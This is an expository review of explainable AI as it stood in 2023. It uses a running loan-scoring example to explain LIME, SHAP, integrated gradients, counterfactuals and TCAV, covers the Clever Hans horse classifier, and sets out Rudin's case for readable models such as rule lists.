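# The state of explainable AI in 2023: what was established, what stayed open, and the gap between methods and users

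## What explainable AI is and where the field stood in 2023

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules for turning inputs into outputs by training on data, rather than from a programmer. Many of these models combine their inputs in such complex ways that nobody, including the engineers who built them, can follow how a particular output came about. XAI researchers develop methods for explaining these models, and some also study how people use the explanations.

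Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and lends only to people who score 50 or more. It rejects an applicant who scores 30. The applicant asks why, hoping to learn what to change before applying again. The loan officer also asks why, but wants to know whether the score makes sense in this case or whether someone mistyped an income. The engineer who maintains the model is looking for patterns that held among past borrowers but won't hold among next year's. A financial regulator wants to know whether the bank treats its applicants fairly.

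In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) worked through a loan case of this kind and sorted the people involved by role. They separated the employee who talks to applicants from the senior staff, who set the lending rules and so really make the decisions. They also included the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model. These people's interests can conflict. An applicant who learns exactly what raises a score can game the model, so the lender has a reason to limit the detail in its explanations.

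### The terms

An *opaque model*, or black box, is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A bank can end the secrecy by publishing its model, but that does not make the model less complex. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites a list by the computer scientist Ed Felten that adds two more complaints, that a decision is unreasonable and that it is unjust. Even if the bank explains exactly how its model reached its decision, the applicant may still object to the criterion it used. Of the four problems, Mueller and colleagues see complexity as the one XAI might help with.

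A *readable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. An example is a scorecard that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts fifteen for a missed payment. Researchers usually call such models "interpretable" or "glass-box".

For an opaque model, people have to rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's 30. A *global* explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as what it rewards and penalises across all applicants, which a local explanation does not provide.

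Two kinds of explanation come up often. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to one output, such as minus 15 for missed payments and minus 12 for existing debt. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, compute these numbers from how the output changes when the inputs are altered. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, as in "with a third less debt, the score would have been 50".

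*Faithfulness*, also called fidelity or correctness, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can have either property without the other. If the bank's model marks people down for their postcode, an explanation that cites their debts is plausible but not faithful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that identifies horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures. An attribution that highlights the watermark is faithful, even though it looks absurd to a person.

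The applicant and the loan officer are both *end users*, people who did not build the system but use it or are subject to its decisions. *Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, as the officer would if they relayed a refusal based on a mistyped income. A *user study* is an experiment or interview study in which people receive explanations and researchers record their answers, decisions or needs.

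Authors do not agree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Many use the words as synonyms. Others reserve "interpretable" for readable models and "explainable" for opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Tomsett and colleagues define explainability as the degree to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability as the degree to which a particular person can understand and use that information. The same model can therefore be interpretable to the engineer but not to the applicant. Some researchers consider the search for definitions futile. Longo and colleagues want the field to agree on common definitions, and ask authors to at least state what they mean until it does.

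### From expert systems to deep learning

The problem of explaining AI decisions is older than the term "explainable AI". In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes the question answerer that let a physician inspect the advice and the reasoning behind it. A doctor could also ask MYCIN why it had not reached some other conclusion. These explanations were easy to produce because they restated rules that people had written.

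The explanations that early expert systems gave did not satisfy users. By the mid-1980s researchers were confronting these limits, and in 1988 two of them, Johanna Moore and William Swartout, called it a myth that a recap of a program's steps amounts to an explanation. Mueller and colleagues put the objection this way: the text might be true and still not make sense to users or tell them what they wanted to know. A second generation of systems therefore kept track of what the user knew and was trying to do, and some reused the expert rules for teaching. In a 1995 test of SHERLOCK, a tutoring program for electronics fault-finding, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed practitioners with ten or more after about 25 hours of training. Because the training was so long, the result is little evidence of what a few lines of text beside a loan score could do.

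Interest in expert systems then faded, and so did research on explaining them. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. They were one of several groups applying the older explanation techniques to simulated agents.

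Deep learning revived research on explanation after the winter. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted in training, of which large models have millions or billions. It contains no written rules to print out. Mueller and colleagues give two reasons for the revival. Users and outside parties could not see how the new systems reached decisions, and so could not defend relying on them, and developers often did not understand their own systems either. Much of the work that followed was aimed at other researchers. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues warned that this third generation of work was again trying to display a system's inner workings, now under harder conditions, and might struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that people had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

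The review was part of a programme meant to avoid that outcome, the XAI programme, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme's target as an end user who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why the software flagged one activity for investigation and passed over another. Eleven teams built models and interfaces, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal that interest in psychology. It also held that an explanation is effective to the extent that it helps people, so it planned experiments in which participants would do the same task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with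 an ordinary system that could not explain itself.

European law pushed in the same direction. Lawyers dispute whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a "right to explanation" of decisions a computer makes about them. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) credits the legislation with turning researchers from pursuing accuracy alone towards interpretable models. Deep learning was spreading in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the field's growth the law caused. The law's effect on who asks for explanations is clearer. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) predicted that the GDPR would give auditors and other examiners a larger role.

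### Two surveys from 2023

Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed 410 articles published between January 2016 and October 2022 and grouped them under four headings. *Data explainability* concerns the data that a model learns from, and *model explainability* concerns models that people can understand from their own structure. *Post-hoc explainability* covers methods that explain a trained model from outside. The fourth heading is *assessment of explanations*, which Ali and colleagues thought earlier reviews had neglected, along with the available software tools and datasets. They also called for the content of explanations to suit the type of user.

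In October 2023, Longo and colleagues listed 27 open problems in explainable AI, grouped into nine categories. The list pools the views of nineteen authors from computer science, philosophy, psychology, law and human-computer interaction, so it is expert judgement, and it does not rank the problems. Four of the nineteen also co-wrote the other survey, so the two are not fully independent. The version that Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) published in the journal *Information Fusion* has 28 problems, still in nine categories. The 2023 version divides as follows.

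| Category, in plain words | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining new types of AI | 2 | Most methods suit models that sort or predict, and do not carry over to text and image generators |
| Improving existing methods | 3 | LIME and SHAP can give different results when their settings change |
| Evaluating methods and explanations | 3 | Researchers lack measures that apply across studies and settings |
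| Clarifying concepts | 3 | Philosophers disagree on whether a partly false account can give understanding |
| Covering several dimensions at once | 2 | An account of how a model works may leave out whether its decision is lawful or fair |
| Making explanations fit human understanding | 4 | A map of important pixels may mean nothing to a layperson |
| Adjusting explanations to people, domains and goals | 3 | A regulator checking for fairness and a rejected applicant need different accounts |
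| Preventing harm from explanations | 4 | A persuasive explanation can lead a user to accept wrong advice |
| Improving the effect on society | 3 | Explanations alone do not correct the imbalance of power between companies and individuals |

The problems on this list differ in difficulty. Making an attribution method less sensitive to its settings is an engineering task with a recognisable end, but the search for an account of understanding that both philosophers and psychologists would accept may never end. The third category affects most of the others, because without an agreed way to evaluate explanations nobody can show that a new method improves on an old one. Longo and colleagues state that no gold standard exists for what makes an explanation good.

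### Technical and practical explainability

A method achieves *technical explainability* if it gives a correct account of a model, and *practical explainability* if a particular person can use that account for their purpose. The bank's engineer might run an attribution method that correctly states how much each of 200 inputs moved the applicant's score, which would be a technical success. The engineer could use the output to find a faulty input, but it would not help the applicant work out what to do about the loan.

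A usable explanation can also be wrong. If an applicant is told "Your debts are too high" when the model was responding to something else, the applicant will pay off the debts and may be refused again. A method therefore has to give explanations that are both accurate and usable, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Users of 1980s expert systems got explanations that were true but of little use to them. With opaque models, the explanation may also be untrue, because a separate procedure has to reconstruct the reasoning that the older programs could simply print.

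Longo and colleagues concede that XAI researchers long designed methods for their peers to understand. Four years earlier, Gunning and Aha had concluded that tests of a model's explainability have to involve the people who use the explanations, even though automatic measurement would be convenient.

Researchers disagree about how to close the gap between methods and users, and some doubt that closing it is worth the effort. Those who favour post-hoc methods would let a bank keep its most accurate lending model, however opaque, and explain the outputs afterwards. Advocates of readable models reply that for such a serious decision the bank should use a model people can follow from the start, often with little loss of accuracy. A third group, drawing on the social sciences, treats explanation as communication and would begin with the question the applicant or loan officer is asking. Sceptics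 would have the bank show through thorough testing that its model works, much as doctors prescribe drugs that have passed clinical trials even when nobody knows how they work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, including large language models, which most older methods do not fit.

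## Explaining opaque models after training: the methods and the case for them

The case for keeping an opaque model starts from accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that a model simple enough for a person to follow is often not accurate enough for the task. Their example is a program that classifies sentences as favourable or unfavourable. The vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules, and a word like "not" changes the meaning of the words around it. Images and sound recordings raise the same difficulty. They therefore propose that engineers choose whatever model predicts best and build the explanation separately, from the model's inputs and outputs. Such a method is called *model-agnostic* because it does not depend on what is inside the model.

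The separation has practical advantages too. A bank can replace its lending model without teaching its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can compare two candidate models using the same kind of explanation for both. It can also adjust the amount of detail to suit the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked patiently through 29,050. A bank that already has an accurate model does not have to retrain it.

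To see what the main methods compute, suppose the bank's model in the loan example has only two inputs, income and debts. The engineer compares the rejected applicant with a *reference applicant*, who has typical income and debts, and runs the model on all four combinations of the two applicants' incomes and debts.

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 60 |
| Applicant's | Reference | 50 |
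| Reference | Applicant's | 54 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 30 |

The applicant's income alone lowers the score by 10 points and the debts alone lower it by 6, but together they lower it by 30. The other 14 points come from the combination, perhaps because the model subtracts more for debts when income is low. An attribution method has to choose how to divide those 14 points between income and debts.

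### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method is based on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave simply near one input, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The procedure has five steps.

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
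2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

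$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $x$ is the input, and $G$ is a family of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted squared error for $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

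Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ lists which of its parts are on or off. $D$ is the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. $\Omega$ was set to rule out explanations with more than a fixed number of parts. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a large image network's output took about ten minutes per picture.

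The loan example has only four possible copies, so the fit can be done by hand. Suppose a copy's weight is divided by three for each input that differs from the applicant's. The weights are then 1 for the applicant, 1/3 for each copy with one change, and 1/9 for the reference applicant. The best-fitting weighted sum gives −20.5 for income and −16.5 for debts. It predicts 30.9 for the applicant, close to the true 30, and 67.9 for the reference applicant, whose true score is 60. The fit is closer for the applicant because the weighting makes errors there count more than errors far away.

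These numbers depend on $\sigma$, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the engineer narrows the neighbourhood until the reference applicant hardly counts, the numbers approach −24 and −20. If the engineer widens it until all four combinations count equally, they become −17 and −13.

With a more irregular model, the choice of range can even reverse the explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a wavy curve over different ranges around a single point. Some of the lines rose and others fell. Someone who followed the most tightly fitted line in search of a score of −10 would have ended up with 91.5. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north, which is enough for a short trip, but on a long one the driver may do better to ignore the compass and join a main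 road. The right range depends on what the person will do with the answer, and the software doesn't have that information.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede two other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result.

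Two later works describe smaller problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random drawing of copies as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a weighted sum can produce any number, while the output it imitates is often a probability between 0 and 1. An engineer can fit the sum to the unbounded score from which the classifier computes the probability, but then the coefficients no longer describe changes in the probability.

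LIME explanations are local, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure to give a wider view of the model. It picks a few cases whose explanations together cover the model's most important features with little repetition.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the change in score. The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches the inputs to the rejected applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes each time. An input's Shapley value is the average change it produces across all possible orders.

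With two inputs there are two orders. If income changes first, the score drops from 60 to 50, and then the debts take it from 50 to 30. That makes −10 for income and −20 for debts. If the debts change first, the score drops from 60 to 54, and then income takes it to 30, which makes −6 for debts and −24 for income. The averages are:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\frac{-10+(-24)}{2}=-17,\qquad \phi_{\text{debts}}=\frac{-20+(-6)}{2}=-13$$

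They add up to −30, exactly the gap between the two applicants. Each input gets its own effect plus half of the 14 points that came from the combination.

For any number of inputs, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values. The bracket is the change in the score when input $i$ also takes the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. In the loan example, this share is always one half.

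Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a reason to prefer this way of dividing the points. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of one number per input, and then set three conditions for such a sum:

- **Local accuracy:** the numbers, added to a base value, equal the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets zero.
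- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual settings fails to do so in the loan example, where its weighted sum gave the applicant 30.9 instead of 30. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style fit return Shapley values, and called this method Kernel SHAP. They named the general approach SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations".

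The proof assumes that it is already clear what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to stand in for it. The loan calculation used the reference applicant's value. Exact SHAP uses the model's average output over everyone who shares the inputs that are present. That average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent. The shortcut can pair one customer's income with another's debts, creating people unlike any real customer. The three conditions therefore determine how to divide the points only after someone has chosen what to compare the applicant with.

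The other difficulty is computation. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so twenty inputs have more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known general method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. SHAP software therefore samples combinations or uses faster formulas for particular types of model. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

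### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Switching pixels on and off in combinations is slow, because a picture may have tens of thousands of them. For neural networks, a quicker method uses the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Standard software computes it for all pixels together. A *saliency map* shows each pixel's importance as brightness or colour, and the simplest saliency maps use the gradient to measure that importance.

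Gradients miss effects that have levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the output. Similarly, a bank's model might stop deducting points once debts pass some level. The gradient would then be zero for the most indebted applicants, even if they were refused a loan because of their debts.

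Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along the whole way from a neutral input to the actual one. The neutral input is the *baseline*, often a black image. For input $i$ the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the black image brightens evenly into the real picture. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total, and to use more steps if they don't.

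Integrated gradients and Shapley values often agree. If the loan score changes at a steady rate as either input moves while the other stays fixed, integrated gradients also give −17 and −13. The methods disagree on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, when both baselines are zero and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

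They used mathematical conditions because they could not determine by experiment whether an odd attribution came from a bad explanation method or a bad model. They also claimed that only their method satisfied these conditions, but that claim did not hold up well. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples, and proves new results with different sets of conditions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which presents a variant of the method, notes that paths other than the straight line also satisfy the original conditions, except possibly the one about treating interchangeable inputs alike.

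The baseline matters at least as much as the path. The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline value, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on a dark spot in a scan. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise would also work as a neutral input, but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For the bank, the baseline determines which difference in scores the attributions explain. If the baseline is a typical customer, they explain why the applicant scored 30 instead of 60. If it is someone who only just got a loan, they explain a gap of 20 points, and the shares may be quite different.

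### Counterfactual explanations

Shapley values don't work as advice because they average a feature's effect over different starting points, and an applicant has only one. In the loan example, income has a value of −17. Adding 17 points back to the applicant's score of 30 gives 47, which is still a refusal. Yet with a typical income and the same debts, the model gives 54 and the bank lends. Adding back the 13 points for debts gives 43, but the model's actual score with typical debts is 50, which is just enough for a loan.

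So the applicant has two valid counterfactual explanations: "with a typical income, your score would have been 54" and "with typical debts, your score would have been 50". Either change alone is enough.

To find such statements for a larger model, Wachter and colleagues turn the usual training procedure around. In training, a program holds the data fixed and adjusts the model. To find a counterfactual, it holds the model fixed and adjusts the data about one person:

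$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the real applicant, $x'$ the altered one, $y'$ the score the applicant wants, and $d$ the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The program looks for an $x'$ that is near $x$ and scores close to $y'$, and raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough. Starting the search from different random values can lead to different answers, which gives the applicant several options.

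A good counterfactual has to meet four aims. One is *proximity*, meaning that the change should be small. To compare a change in income with a change in the number of missed payments, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance between the values of input $k$ for people in the data and the median value of that input. The formula also helps with *sparsity*, the aim of changing few inputs, because adding up absolute differences tends to leave most inputs unchanged. Squaring the differences would favour many small changes.

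*Plausibility* also means here that the altered applicant could exist. Wachter and colleagues at first got implausible results from a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, the search produced fractional values for race. After they restricted race to the two values in the data, it produced an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. With the distance formula above, the results made sense, and mostly concerned the exam score. For both black students in the sample, the changes needed to reach an average predicted grade included being white, which revealed that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged describes only one way to change the outcome, so race may still have affected it.

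Plausibility can fail badly in image models. Researchers can make a network mislabel a picture by altering its pixels so slightly that people see no difference. The altered picture is mathematically a very close counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals will not be reliable for images until researchers can better describe what separates real pictures from artificial ones.

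*Feasibility* means that the person can actually make the change. Nobody can become younger, and a large rise in income may require a new career. The method does not model how one input affects another. Wachter and colleagues argue that such a model is hard to build and unnecessary for some uses, such as spotting that the bank has recorded the wrong income. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may not be feasible. In the loan example, the formula can rank the two options by distance, but only the applicant knows whether getting a raise or paying off debt is more realistic.

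### Concepts and TCAV

Attribution maps show which part of a picture mattered, but not which property of that part. Longo and colleagues describe a map that highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old as evidence for the label "young adult". The model may have responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile, and the map doesn't show which. Concept-based methods address this by measuring the effect of a concept that people can name.

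One example is TCAV, "testing with concept activation vectors". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, illustrate it by asking whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. An analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the numbers that one inner layer produces. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of numbers. The concept activation vector, $v$, is the direction that leads most directly from "random" to "striped".

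Next comes the test itself. For each zebra picture $x$, the analyst calculates how the network's zebra output would change if the inner layer moved slightly in the striped direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's numbers for that picture, and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 would mean a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for nine in ten of these pictures. Because the score covers a whole class of pictures, TCAV gives a global explanation.

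Any collection of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they confirmed some expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures per concept, which the analyst could find with a search engine.

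The TCAV score counts how often a concept raises the output but not by how much, so a concept that raises it only slightly for every picture would score 1. Kim and colleagues note that other versions could use the size of the effect. TCAV also needs access to the network's inner layers, so it is not model-agnostic. And it tests only the concepts the analyst thinks of, a restriction that later methods such as sparse autoencoders are meant to remove.

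### The horse classifier and other faults

The best argument for these methods is that they have exposed faults that accuracy scores did not reveal, most clearly in the case of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright mark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image regions and feeds them to a simple classifier. Averaged over all 20 kinds, the network scored 72 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier 60, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.6 and 80.5.

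To see how each classifier did it, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the output score among the units of the preceding layer according to their contributions, then repeats the division layer by layer until every pixel has a share. The pixels with the largest shares lay on the horse and its rider for the neural network, whereas for the Fisher vector classifier they lay on a small tag in the bottom left corner that named the source of the photograph.

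The researchers found such tags in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures. To test the explanation, they cut the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's prediction stayed the same. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the participants in the competition that used the pictures noticed the tags for many years. The test scores did not reveal the problem, because the test pictures came from the same source and had the same tags.

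Researchers call this kind of model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, so the horse must have been reading the questioner's cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the term covers any machine learning model that relies on unintended cues, or "shortcuts", in its training data.

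Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts them into groups with similar patterns. For horses it found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other signs of show jumping, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide one. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking by eye. The network needed square pictures, so they had filled out the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this produced bands of plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane.

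Other methods have found similar problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test messages. The explanations highlighted words like "Posting", which appeared in the header lines of 22% of the training messages, almost always in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the original test, at 89%, but reached 69% on the web pages, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the program that did worse on them.

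Their better-known example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, is weaker evidence because they built in that fault on purpose. They wanted to test whether people would spot it with LIME's help, and most did.

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a design fault in a network that predicted how molecules behave. The method gave identical numbers to atoms with different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. They traced the problem to the network's structure, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

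In the horse and aeroplane cases, researchers used the explanation to form a suspicion, then confirmed it with an experiment on the model. This is a good way to use a method that may sometimes be wrong, because the experiment catches the errors. But it only works for people who can change an input and rerun the model, such as an engineer at the bank, and that usually excludes a rejected applicant. The horse explanation was also easy to judge, because anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse. Longo and colleagues point out that an attribution on a complex biological sequence is much harder to judge.

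### Is an approximation good enough?

Critics object that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that these explanations are approximate, but argue that they are still useful. They point out that people rely on doctors' accounts of their own reasoning even though those accounts are often inaccurate, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also argue that a doctor who can predict how a system's output would change with a patient's data has some understanding of the system, even without knowing its internal steps.

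The comparison with science only partly supports the defence. A physicist usually knows when it is safe to ignore friction, but a doctor looking at a heatmap seldom knows how far it departs from the model, unless the software reports this error, as the LIME paper suggested. Hatherley and colleagues treat post-hoc explanations as one aid among several, and would also tell doctors how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and how its makers designed it. Experiments are needed to test whether such explanations match the model and whether they improve people's decisions, and the results so far are mixed.

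Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2016 that explaining opaque models after training has limits. Explanations of different outputs can seem to contradict each other, because a complex model may use the same input in different ways for different people. A set of local explanations may not give a clear view of the whole model. Where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, an opaque model may be unacceptable. They also accepted that a readable model may be the better choice when it is just as accurate, which means that much of their case depends on how often readable models are less accurate.

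## Using models that people can read: the case and the cost in accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate than opaque ones. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation is wrong somewhere.
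2. Decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit are too serious to rest on explanations that may be wrong.
3. For many of these decisions, a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one.
4. People should therefore use a readable model for them.

If an explanation matches the model's output for 90% of people, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which group they are in. An explanation can also reproduce the outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

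A simpler explanation isn't necessarily wrong, though, because a statement can leave things out and still be true. "With typical debts, your score would have been 50" covers a tiny part of the bank's model and is exactly right about that part. Rudin argues that such partial truths are often not enough. The bank seldom knows which change would be easiest for the applicant, and heatmaps can leave out so much that, in one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

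She also has practical reasons for preferring models that people can read. COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and a judge who could read the model would see that and allow for it. The tool also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms would contain at least one error.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. She expects companies to resist, because they would struggle to charge for a model that fits on an index card. Applicants might game a published model, but she argues that raising a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. Paying off debts does make an applicant more creditworthy, but changing an input that is only correlated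 with repayment is less likely to.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. Rudin's example, which a program called CORELS learned from data, predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

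CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program uses mathematical results to discard most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

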